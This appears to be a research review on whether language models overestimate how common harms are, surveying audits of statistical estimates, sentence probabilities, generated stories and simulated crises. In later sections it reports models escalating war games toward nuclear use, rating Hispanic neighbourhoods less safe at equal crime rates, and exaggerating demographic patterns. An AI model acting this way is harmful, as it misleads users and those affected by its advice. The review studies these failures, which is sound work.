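Laboratory studies can randomly assign exposure, but only in small amounts. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short, realistic news report of a death and then estimate how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occurred. A sad report raised all the estimates, and by about as much for causes unrelated to the story as for related ones. A report of a happy event lowered the estimates.

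That experiment is good evidence that the news can change frequency estimates, but not that readers copy the frequencies in the news, because copying should raise the estimate for the reported cause more than for the others. The readers' mood seems to have caused the change, and a mood may pass within hours.

In 1981, Jennings Bryant and colleagues came closer to the long exposure that cultivation theory describes by having students follow light or heavy viewing schedules for six weeks. Heavy viewing of action programmes in which wrongdoers escaped punishment increased anxiety. Six weeks is still short, because the theory concerns a lifetime of viewing. A person who watches four hours a day sees nearly 15,000 hours of television in a decade, so a two-hour laboratory session adds only about a hundredth of one per cent to that total.

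The results of a viewing session are hard to interpret whether or not it has an effect. If it has no effect, the participants may already have learned all they would from television years ago. An effect may only mean that the session made a few examples easier to recall for the next hour. Jamieson and Romer accept that only a controlled experiment with long exposure could clearly test whether violent drama causes fear.

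Social media feeds make longer exposure easier to observe. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied users of Bluesky, a social network where people can choose among feeds. They compared 66,113 users who had begun to interact with a news feed to 74,850 who never did, matching the two groups on how often they posted, what they wrote about and how they wrote. Those who used the feed came to write more like it, mainly in topic and formality.

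So people's writing can drift toward what they read, which is much closer to what pretraining does to a language model. But the users chose when to start using the feed. Someone who had just become interested in politics might begin liking news posts and writing about politics in the same week, and matching on earlier behaviour wouldn't catch that. The study also measured language rather than beliefs, and a user who writes about crime more often may not think crime is more common.

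### Estimates and fear

Frequency estimates and fear seem to respond to the media in different ways. In Shrum's account, people form attitudes while viewing, but they estimate frequency when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so a reminder or a moment's thought can change the estimate. Consistent with this, Shrum, James Burroughs and Aric Rindfleisch found in 2005 that the link between television and materialistic values was stronger among viewers who paid close attention and liked to think. By contrast, careful thought weakened the link between television and frequency estimates.

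The evidence on fear isn't consistent either. Holbert and colleagues found that watching television news and police reality shows predicted fear of crime, but watching crime dramas did not. This doesn't fit well with the time series, in which drama predicted fear, but it is consistent with the idea that viewers react more to what they believe is real. Pachur cites a study that followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in how risky things seemed to them.

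A rise in fear is therefore poor evidence of a rise in estimated frequency, and only the results on estimates are directly relevant to language models. Those results suggest that people's estimates are modestly distorted, most clearly for a few heavily reported harms such as tornadoes and perhaps homicide. They don't show that skewed reporting makes people overestimate harm in general. Most of the largest errors in the 1978 study were underestimates, and participants put diabetes deaths at a small fraction of the true number.

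## Asking models for numbers and checking official statistics

The simplest test of whether a model overestimates harm is to ask it how common various harms are and compare its answers with official statistics. This test addresses the last of the four links, whether a skew affects a model's answers or conduct, but it covers only the estimates a model states explicitly.

Researchers have asked models many thousands of statistical questions, but most of their audits recorded only how often or by how much the answers were wrong, not whether they tended to overestimate harm.

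### Large errors in no recorded direction

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. One statistic was maternal mortality, the number of women who die per 100,000 live births, but most of the others were unrelated to harm. The models made large errors everywhere, and larger ones about poorer countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa.

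This scale divides the gap between the answer and the true figure by the larger of the two. If a country's maternal mortality is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both get an error of 0.5, so the score doesn't show whether a model overestimated or underestimated the danger.

Thirteen of the 20 models gave answers closest to the 2021 figures, although newer data existed. Some of the errors may therefore come from outdated figures. When a rate has fallen, as the American homicide rate has since 2021, an outdated figure is too high and can look like a bias toward harm.

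Much newer models still make large errors. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got 66 to 79% right for the UK and the US. For Nigeria, no model got more than 31% right in any of five languages. In a larger test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% about culture, but only 26% about statistics.

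These scores don't show whether the models guessed too high or too low either. The models could answer with any number, but the marking allowed only for rounding and small differences in form, so a near miss and a tenfold overestimate both counted as wrong.

The result weakens one reason to expect models to be accurate about harm, namely that their corpora contain official tables as well as stories. All the Nigerian figures were public. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models failed to learn them because they appear in tables inside PDF reports, while pretraining text is mostly running prose, but they didn't test this explanation. Also, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from a single survey report, so the main test covers fewer separate facts than it seems to. The test across 54 countries used a much wider range of figures and gave a similar result.

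The American homicide rate is probably one of the easiest statistics about harm for a model to learn, because news reports and encyclopedia articles repeat it constantly. But a model may have seen many stories about violence in Nigeria and hardly any usable figures. If skewed text distorts explicit estimates, the distortion should be largest for countries where the model has no number to recall, so an audit that asks only about the United States could miss it.

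### Three options and a museum poster

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests what people know about the world, used multiple-choice questions instead. Its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes 365 questions about global development that people usually get wrong. Each has three options, graded as correct, wrong and very wrong. The researchers put every question to the chatbots in 108 different wordings. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) marked the answers, and a mark counted if at least two of them agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the chatbots tested, so the markers weren't independent of the test. A chatbot's score on a question was the share of its answers that were correct, excluding evasive or unusable ones. Random guessing would score about 33%.

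WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide, dates the test to the start of 2025 and notes that the chatbots far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions. A student project, *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, used a later version of Gapminder's public data that includes models from later in 2025, though all the models in both sources are now old. In the later data, OpenAI's o3 did best, and every model was right about half the time or more. Newer models didn't always do better. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

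The wording of the prompt sometimes changed the answer. One question was what share of the world's waste North America generates, with the options 14%, 28% and 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 42% when told to write text for a museum poster that would attract visitors, but chose the correct answer, 14%, when told to describe in three steps how it reached its conclusion.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poster, because the second prompt also asked for reasoning, which may have improved the answer by itself. It is also a single example that Gapminder chose as an illustration. The model may still have exaggerated because the poster was meant to attract visitors, which would fit the idea that a model uses different frequencies for different tasks. A fair test of this would use many questions and ask for the same number of reasoning steps in both prompts.

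The waste question also shows why wrong answers need careful interpretation. Its correct option is the lowest of the three, so a model that chose at random would overestimate North America's waste two times in three and never underestimate it.

Gapminder's public data include the text of every option, so a researcher could label each wrong answer as gloomier or rosier than the truth and count how often models choose each kind. The researcher would then need to compare those counts with random guessing. Suppose 80% of the wrong options (an invented figure) are gloomier because Gapminder looked for questions on which people are too pessimistic. Then 80% of a random guesser's mistakes would be gloomy, and only a model with a clearly higher share would show a pessimistic bias. Even a higher share would be weak evidence about the news, since many of the questions concern progress in areas like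 schooling and electricity rather than how often dramatic harms occur.

### Statistics that probably appear nowhere in writing

A model that has memorised the homicide rate can repeat it regardless of the impression of violence it got from the rest of its training data. Researchers who want to study that impression need questions whose answers the model can't recall.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, made such questions by calculating averages for randomly chosen subgroups in large public datasets. For example, a question might be about the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Anyone with the data can calculate the answer, but probably no one has published it, so a model has to estimate it from what it has learned about weight, diabetes and the other conditions.

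The test used 178 statistics from an American health survey, a set of job advertisements and a database of company finances. Models had to give a probability distribution for each statistic, such as a bell curve, so that the researchers could check both the estimate (the curve's centre) and the model's confidence in it (the curve's width). The researchers then compared the centre with an estimate made from a few real cases from the same subgroup. The table shows how often the estimate from o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, was closer to the truth than the sample estimate.

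| Data | 5 cases | 10 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 60% | 38% |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Jobs | 37% | 22% | 9% |

So for health, the model's general knowledge was more useful than data on five or ten people, but less useful than data on 30. The model looked worse when judged by average error than by these percentages, because some of its estimates were very far off. Most of the models had average errors at least as large as those of the five-case samples.

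The models were also overconfident about health and company finances, though they were underconfident about jobs. If a model's bell curves are well calibrated, 80% of true values fall within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For company finances, even the best models' curves captured 80% of true values only within about three standard deviations.

Unlike the audits described above, this one recorded whether the models' estimates were too high or too low. If a model's distributions are unbiased, a quarter of the true values should fall in the lowest quarter of their distributions. For every family of models, more than a quarter did, so the models tended to overestimate.

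Most of the statistics were things like salaries, company funding and cholesterol, so these overestimates are not evidence that models overestimate harm. They make evidence about harm harder to interpret, because if models tend to overestimate salaries, a high estimate for homicide may be part of the same general tendency. An audit of harm therefore needs ordinary quantities for comparison. News coverage could explain some of the errors about companies, since large funding rounds get more attention than small ones, but it is a poor explanation for overestimates in all three datasets.

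Renda and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the amount of reasoning and the way they asked for the distribution, but none of these changes made much difference. The same method would work well for harm, because death records include each person's age, sex and home state. A researcher could ask a model what share of deaths among men in their fifties in three particular states were homicides, a figure that is easy to calculate but probably isn't in the model's training data.

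### Deaths in air strikes

The clearest evidence of a model overestimating harm comes from a study of a very old one, GPT-3.5. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked it how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli air strikes in Gaza and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurdish targets. They took the strikes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) global database of violent events. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

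The study is best known for comparing languages. GPT-3.5 gave death tolls 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a small check of ten strikes from each conflict.

A difference between languages doesn't show which answers are too high, but Steinert and Kazenwadel also looked up how many deaths Arabic news outlets had reported for the Israeli strikes. The news figures matched the database, while GPT-3.5's were significantly higher in both languages, so the model was not simply repeating inflated numbers from the Arabic press.

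The researchers think GPT-3.5 couldn't connect each strike with its own death toll, so it gave numbers from more famous attacks or totals for a whole campaign. Strikes that kill many people get more coverage, so a number taken from a well-known strike will usually be too high. If this is right, the model would overestimate deaths even if every report in the corpus were accurate. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of errors and didn't trace any answer back to the training text.

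The study is about how deadly particular attacks were, though, not how common attacks are. Some of the errors could lead to an undercount of attacks. GPT-3.5's answers were often denials that a strike had happened or descriptions of a different event, and these errors were much more common in Hebrew and Turkish than in Arabic and Kurdish. The same model could therefore exaggerate the deaths in some attacks and omit others altogether.

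Current models contain far more information about individual events, and many can look them up, so they may not make the same mistake about these strikes. The mechanism could still cause errors about events that received little coverage.

War deaths are also hard to check models against. The UCDP database gives low, best and high estimates of deaths for events, and *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) treats the recorded deaths as an undercount. An auditor who used only the best estimates might judge a model's figure too high when it was closer to the truth than the database's. Death certificates in rich countries are a safer standard to start with.

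### Neighbourhoods with the same crime rate

Among recent audits, *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. Nguyen and Lin asked seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe) how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. They compared the ratings with recorded violent crime.

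In Los Angeles, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the violent crime rate, so it generally rated neighbourhoods with more crime as less safe. But the ratings also depended on residents' ethnicity. The researchers matched 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods that had similar crime rates but very different shares of Hispanic residents. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe on average. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for the smallest model to 2.3 for DeepSeek V4, and was 1.9 for GPT-4o.

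Differences in income could explain part of the gap within pairs, but a separate analysis that controlled for both crime and income found the same bias in every model. In Chicago, crime and the share of Black residents rise together so closely that the researchers couldn't separate their effects.

They also told GPT-4o-mini how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city, but the bias in Los Angeles remained. A model given the relevant statistic can therefore still make a judgment that reflects something else, which is a reason not to treat an accurate explicit estimate as proof that a model's advice is sound.

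The results fit the idea that associations in text can make a place seem more dangerous than its crime rate suggests, but they don't show that the amount of text is responsible. When Nguyen and Lin controlled for how often each neighbourhood's name appears in the Dolma corpus, the bias stayed about the same. However, that count covered every mention of the name, so it didn't distinguish a neighbourhood that appears mostly in restaurant reviews from one that appears mostly in crime reports. Counting how often each name appears alongside violent crime would be a better test.

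The study also can't show whether models overestimate danger in general, because a rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a known crime rate. A model could rate every neighbourhood as safer than it is and still show the same bias between neighbourhoods.

### How the format changes the answer

The form of a question can create an apparent bias or hide a real one. Multiple-choice options limit how wrong a model can be and hint at the right range. If a question about the homicide rate offers 6, 12 and 18 per 100,000, it can't reveal that a model would have answered 60. Asking for a number without giving options avoids both problems, but a model may misread the units. One small model in the OpenEstimate test did this so badly that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others', and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In an audit of harm, confusing deaths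 per 100,000 with deaths per million would look like a tenfold bias.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking a model for several estimates and averaging them can make the answer less accurate. In problems where models had to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test, asking for several estimates with weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for several estimates without weights. The increase came from the request for weights, which led models to produce worse estimates. Using the weights in the average, instead of counting each estimate equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Models made almost no error when the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic in short steps.

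These problems gave the models all the numbers they needed, so they tested calculation rather than knowledge of the world. Averaging a model's estimates is also unreliable when the harm is rare. If a model estimates 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the middle estimate is 1% but the ordinary average is 3.7%. Estimates can't fall below zero but can rise far above the true rate, so averaging would make rare harms look more common even if the model had no bias. A median or a geometric mean largely avoids this.

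Words are worse than numbers for measuring frequency. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe sets of simulated probabilities by choosing from a list of phrases that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The probabilities supposedly concerned one of six subjects, such as floods, cancer, restaurants or seeing the northern lights. Models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. Changing only the subject could also affect how well they did.

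This could matter a lot for harm, because a model might call a 5% risk of a bad meal "unlikely" but use more alarming words for a 5% risk of a flood. The study's score measured only whether a model's words conveyed higher likelihood as the probabilities rose, so it can't show whether the words for floods were too alarming. Giving the models a summary of the probabilities reduced the effect of the subject on their wording, but they still chose words poorly.

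Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably help either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how models interpret probability words and found that explanations may make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. For at least two models, asking for an explanation seemed to cause new errors, such as reversing the scale partway through an answer.

Refusals can distort an audit too. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe. If a model refuses to estimate the most severe harms and a researcher drops those questions, the remaining answers may overstate the model's accuracy.

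Web search changes what an audit measures, because the model can look up the official figure. In the WorldBench test, connecting one model to the web reduced its average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and almost eliminated the gap in error between rich and poor countries. This is a strong reason to expect search to correct many errors about death rates, provided the model finds a good source and relies on it.

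However, models aren't good at deciding which sources to trust. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a news site gave a figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. Across nearly 670,000 trials, models were hardly more likely to change their answer when the site was reliable, or when the figure would bring them closer to the truth. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at recognising accurate claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

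The most recent models in that test were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and the researchers supplied the claims instead of letting models search. A similar error appeared in a test of real search products. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on BBC reports from the same day. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes one of the mistakes. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found a widely repeated figure of 10 to 12% on an English-language site and answered 10%. A chatbot could pick up a widely repeated, exaggerated crime figure in the same way, even if its estimate without searching would have been right.

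### A small audit that would test the claim

None of these audits compares dramatic and undramatic harms that are equally common. That comparison would be inexpensive to run, and it is the one that can separate the effect of coverage from compression and from a general tendency to overestimate.

A researcher could choose 20 pairs of causes from one year of American death records. The two causes in each pair should have killed about the same number of people, but one should have a high coverage ratio and the other a low one. Ideally, half the pairs would use national totals and the other half would use subgroups, such as men in their fifties in three states. A model can probably recall many of the national totals, but it would have to estimate the rest. If its answers were accurate for the totals but too high for dramatic causes in the subgroups, memorised statistics would be hiding a skew.

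The researcher should ask for an open-ended numerical estimate and state the year and unit in each question. Some questions should give the figure for a common cause of death as a reference and others the figure for a rare one, because a single reference figure changed people's estimates so much in the 1978 study of causes of death. Each question should start a new conversation, and the full set should be run with web search off and then on. With 40 causes, five wordings, two reference figures, two search settings and ten repeats, this makes 8,000 questions per model.

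The score for each answer would be ln(estimate/true number), which is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. Suppose homicide and a disease each killed 20,000 people in some group, and a model estimates 60,000 for homicide and 30,000 for the disease. The scores are 1.10 and 0.41. The model overestimated both, perhaps because it overestimates most things, but the difference of 0.69, or ln 2, means that it inflated the homicide number by twice as large a factor as the disease number.

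Twenty pairs would be enough to find a large skew. If the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.37, or a factor of 1.45. The audit would probably detect a model that overstated dramatic causes twofold relative to others, but it could miss a 20% overstatement. Repeating the same questions wouldn't help much, because precision depends mainly on the number of different pairs.

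A few extra questions would help explain a positive result. Fatal accidents would be a useful control because newspapers barely overstate how common they are. Asking about happy events that get a lot of attention, such as lottery jackpots, would show whether models overestimate how common all newsworthy events are or only harmful ones. The researcher should also report refusals separately for dramatic and undramatic causes, and check whether repeated answers vary more for one group than the other.

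A model's estimates should be judged against official statistics, not by whether they reproduce human errors. *CogBias* (2026), which tests whether models share human biases, describes homicides and plane crashes as hazards that people systematically overestimate. But people in the 1978 study overestimated homicide only relative to equally common causes of death. A model could likewise underestimate homicide while underestimating diseases that kill as many people even more. Someone who asked only about homicide would conclude that the model underestimates harm and miss the skew.

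Running the audit on each training stage of an open model such as OLMo 2 would also show whether the gap between dramatic and undramatic causes grows or shrinks after pretraining. The researcher would have to write the questions as sentences for the pretrained version to complete, and use the same sentences at every stage so that a change in format isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

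## Estimates implied by models' predictions, stories and decisions

A chatbot's response can depend on an unstated estimate of how common something is when it finishes a report, writes a story or judges whether something is safe. People make such requests more often than they ask for a death rate. Researchers have looked for these implicit estimates in the probabilities that models assign to sentences, the text they write and the choices they make. Most of these studies had another purpose, so they give only indirect evidence of how common models take harm to be.

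### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Kauf and colleagues tested five pretrained models on pairs of sentences describing events. When one event was possible and the other impossible, the models gave the possible one a higher probability in 93 to 98% of pairs. When both were possible, the models gave the likelier one a higher probability in only 74 to 84% of pairs, while people's average ratings were higher for the likelier one in 95%.

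Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one cause. It could lead a model to predict unlikely events about as readily as likely ones, while impossible events hardly appear in text at all. If so, the models copied a skew in their training data, but the researchers didn't count how often these events appear in a corpus. Another possible explanation is that the difference between likely and unlikely events is smaller, and so harder to learn from any text. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by 0.38 on average when one event was unlikely, and by 0.78 when it was impossible.

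The models' mistakes don't closely match what the news covers either. Most of the models gave a higher probability to a child scolding a principal than to the reverse, which fits the idea that they had learned from stories about unusual events. But most also gave a higher probability to a trainee teaching a craftsman than to the reverse, and there is no obvious reason for anyone to report that. Accuracy on these harder pairs rose steadily with model size, and the largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

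Two papers from 2025 report different results on how well the probability a model gives a sentence reflects whether the event it describes could happen. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues found that five models, on average, gave ordinary events the highest probability, improbable events a lower one and impossible events one lower still. A program that only looked up word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate these categories, so the models had learned more than how often word sequences occur. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues tested 35 pretrained models and found that, under some conditions, every model performed at or below chance at giving a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one.

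The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of words.

| Test | Possible but unusual | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | chilling a drink using snow | chilling a drink using fire |
| Michaelov and colleagues, easier pair | a patient discovers the cure for a disease | a stamp discovers it |
| Michaelov and colleagues, hardest pair | a guest discovers the cure for a disease | a medication discovers it |

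Medications are more closely associated with cures than guests are. The models gave extra probability to words that fit the topic, even when those words made the sentence impossible. In the hardest pairs, this effect was stronger than the effect of whether the subject could discover things. Hu and colleagues didn't use pairs like these, since snow and fire both fit a phrase about temperature. Michaelov and colleagues tested a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and none of any size scored above chance on the hardest pairs at any point in training.

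A model can nevertheless contain information that its sentence probabilities obscure. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers that models compute internally while processing a sentence. They averaged the difference between these numbers for, say, possible and impossible sentences, and used the result to classify new ones. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability, even for pairs with misleading words. Some of these pairs came from the same psychology experiment from which Michaelov and colleagues took their English sentences.

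Sentence probabilities are an unreliable measure of a model's sense of danger because they also reflect how well words fit their context. A model may give "stabbed" a high probability in a sentence about a dark alley, even if people rarely get stabbed in alleys. These papers also used human judgments as their standard, rather than true frequencies. People in *Shades of Zero* gave improbable events, such as chilling a drink with snow, an average likelihood of 46 on a scale from 0 to 100, so their ratings can't be read as the percentage of people who do these things.

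The method that Lepori and colleagues used might work better for harm. A researcher could use ordinary events with known rates to look for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates common events from rare ones, then check whether murder falls closer to the common end than an undramatic cause of death with the same rate. This would reduce the effect of topic and wording. The researcher would first have to show that the direction tracks how often events happen rather than how often they appear in text.

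### Diseases in the corpus, the model and the population

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared models with both their own training text and real disease statistics, which none of those papers did. They searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte open corpus of English text, for 89 diseases and counted how often words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups appeared nearby. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. For each disease they filled in ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by each model's scores for the completed sentences.

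The researchers found usable official prevalence figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases, from a federal health survey. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence (tau near zero) at any model size. They usually agreed better with the corpus counts, especially for gender, but the match wasn't close. The group that a model ranked first for a disease was often not the one that appeared with it most in the corpus. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the corpus Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. The rankings matched the corpus no better for diseases it mentioned more often, and for gender the larger models matched it less closely than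 the smaller ones.

For race, part of the mismatch with real prevalence arises because prevalence is a rate within each group, while the counts and the test sentences are about how many patients belong to each group. Suppose one group makes up 60% of a population and another 1%, and a disease is twice as common in the smaller group. The larger group still has 30 times as many patients, so patients do "usually" belong to it. A corpus that mentioned every patient once would also put the larger group first. *Cross-Care* would treat both rankings as wrong. White people were the most mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, which is roughly what their share of the American population would produce without any bias in reporting. The search also did not distinguish mentions of white patients from mentions of white blood cells.

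That objection doesn't apply to gender, because there are about as many men as women. The English gender rankings of Llama 2 70B, a larger model from 2023 with a broader corpus, had an average tau of −0.47 with real prevalence. With two groups, each disease scores either 1 or −1, so the model put the right sex first for only 4 of the 15 diseases. The version that its developer had trained with human feedback scored −0.07, or 7 out of 15, which is about what chance would give.

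For race, Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the same model. The table gives the results in English.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Diseases with Black people ranked first | Diseases with white people ranked first | Tau with real prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 70 | 19 | −0.11 |
| Human feedback | 86 | 3 | −0.21 |
| Examples of good replies | 65 | 24 | −0.13 |
| Examples, then preferred replies | 54 | 34 | −0.13 |
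| Further pretraining on medical text | 60 | 29 | −0.19 |

None of the later training, including additional training on medical text, brought the models' rankings of the groups closer to real prevalence. Training on human feedback changed the rankings most, while training on examples of good replies hardly changed them.

However, these rankings probably don't measure what a model has learned about diseases. Given the same sentences in Spanish, the pretrained model ranked Black people first for all 89 diseases. In Chinese and French, it ranked white people first for all 89. Disease rates among Americans don't change with the language of the question, and no group has the highest rate of every disease, so the scores probably depend heavily on how the words for each group fit the sentence. In Chinese, the model ranked men first among gender groups for 88 diseases before training on human feedback,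 and non-binary people first for 88 afterward.

*Cross-Care* is therefore weak evidence that models copy a skew, and the skew it measured concerns which groups have a disease rather than how common the disease is. A better test could use its counts to divide each disease's mentions by its number of patients, then check whether models overestimate the prevalence of the diseases with the most mentions per patient. Asking about the disease alone would also avoid the problems caused by the words for race and gender.

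### What models write

Early models sometimes predicted very bad outcomes for everyday events. Shwartz and Choi asked several models what happened as a result of a man turning on a tap. In one continuation from the largest version of GPT-2, his blood sprayed everywhere. When the prompt was about the man getting a parking ticket, and the researchers used a method that searches for highly probable text, two versions of GPT-2 predicted that he would be arrested. An even older model predicted that he would pay the ticket. People rarely write about a parking ticket that somebody simply paid, so we would expect a model that copied its corpus to predict an arrest. However, a handful of examples can't show how often models made such predictions.

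Results in the same study hint that the models had learned what is newsworthy rather than what is harmful. When BERT filled in the blank in "The person is ___", its top choice was "killed", slightly ahead of "married". But when the blank came straight after "The person", "wins" tied with "died" for first place, and "loses" scored about a ninth as high as "wins".

Current assistants seem to err the other way, at least in tone. In *From conflict to concealment*, Hejazi, Franch and colleagues argue that assistants present a conflict-free version of human life because developers train them to be neutral, inclusive and constructive. They base this on their own prompts and case studies, and don't count conflicts in a sample of stories. They also found that targeted prompts easily brought hidden biases back. If this holds for violence as well, post-training may hide a model's inflated estimate of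 how common violence is without removing it, and a cheerful story would be weak evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

A story without violence may also be more accurate than one with it. Gerbner's team used a rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people a year, which is about one per person every 114,000 days. If a model wrote a thousand accounts of an ordinary person's day, an accurate set would probably include no violent crime against a main character. An assistant that avoids conflict in its stories could therefore look badly biased compared with human fiction and still be closer to real life.

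Patient descriptions for medical teaching are a fairer test than stories, because a teacher who asks for typical cases wants them to resemble real patients. Travis Zack and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences when it wrote such cases. The model may have overestimated how strongly diseases are linked to particular groups, or it may have chosen the most likely kind of patient too often. A model that correctly estimates that 60% of the patients with some condition are women may still write only about women, just as GPT-4o always gave the more likely answer in the test by Jang and colleagues. Exaggerated cases can mislead medical students whatever causes them, but to find the cause, a researcher would also have to ask the model what share of patients are women.

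A model's choices can also be more or less violent than its probabilities suggest. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) used ten descriptions of everyday conflicts from a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people. They told the models to answer as people of various ages and races from various American counties. When the models had to choose from ten possible reactions, they always picked the most passive one.

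The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten pacifist, non-violent and violent replies. They couldn't get these probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, so they used Llama 3.1 8B instead. The violent reply ranked first in 13% of cases for Llama, 31% for Mixtral 8x22B, 36% for the smaller of two DeepSeek models, 51% for Mistral 7B and 77% for the larger DeepSeek model, which has 32 billion parameters. Random ranking would put the violent reply first a third of the time, so only two of the five models were clearly above that level.

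The numbers are too weak to support Myers and Gao's conclusion that the models camouflage violent tendencies, because the probability of a whole reply depends on its length and wording as well as on what it describes. The 77% may partly reflect violent replies being short or using common phrases. The questions are also about what somebody would do in a quarrel, so even a perfect measure of these probabilities would not give a model's estimate of how many quarrels turn violent among people in general.

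Criminologists know that adolescents tend to be more prone to violence than older adults, but the models gave violent replies a lower probability when they answered as a 15-year-old than as someone older. Myers and Gao suspect that the lower probability was a safeguard in case a real teenager was asking. If so, post-training made violence look rarer in the group where it is more common.

### Simulated international crises

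In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each day, a model chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons. None calmed the crisis over the course of a simulation, and all tended to start arms races.

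Rivera and colleagues suspected that the models' training data was partly responsible. Scholars of international relations write a lot about how crises escalate and much less about how they calm down. This reporting bias is a plausible cause, but the simulations couldn't test it because the models had presumably all been trained on much the same literature.

Differences between models count somewhat against this explanation. *Managing Escalation* describes another set of simulations in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their training texts probably overlapped a great deal, so another factor, such as model size or post-training, must have contributed. A shared skew could still have made both models more aggressive.

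Newer models are less prone to all-out war than the early results might suggest. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), all the models made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, though still quite readily, and strategic nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, the top of the escalation scale, in two games, but it had chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other, and a random element in the simulation added the rest. Counting only the outcomes would therefore wrongly suggest that the model chose all-out war in those games.

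The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that models may learn from training how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The corpus alone explains this poorly, because histories of war are full of surrenders, armistices and peace treaties, and a model that simply copied them would sometimes give in. A model might refuse to concede if it had learned from books on strategy that concessions invite further demands, but that would be a belief about how opponents behave rather than an estimate of how often crises end in war.

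The rules of a game can also make aggression the sensible choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a fictional country competing with a rival for a resource. In each round, both countries chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. The researchers supplied the history of the first nine rounds, and the model chose only its own country's move in the tenth. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and level 10 was a nuclear launch that eliminated the rival and ended the game. A model could recommend a launch because the rules offered complete victory without retaliation, even if it estimated that nuclear war was very rare in the real world.

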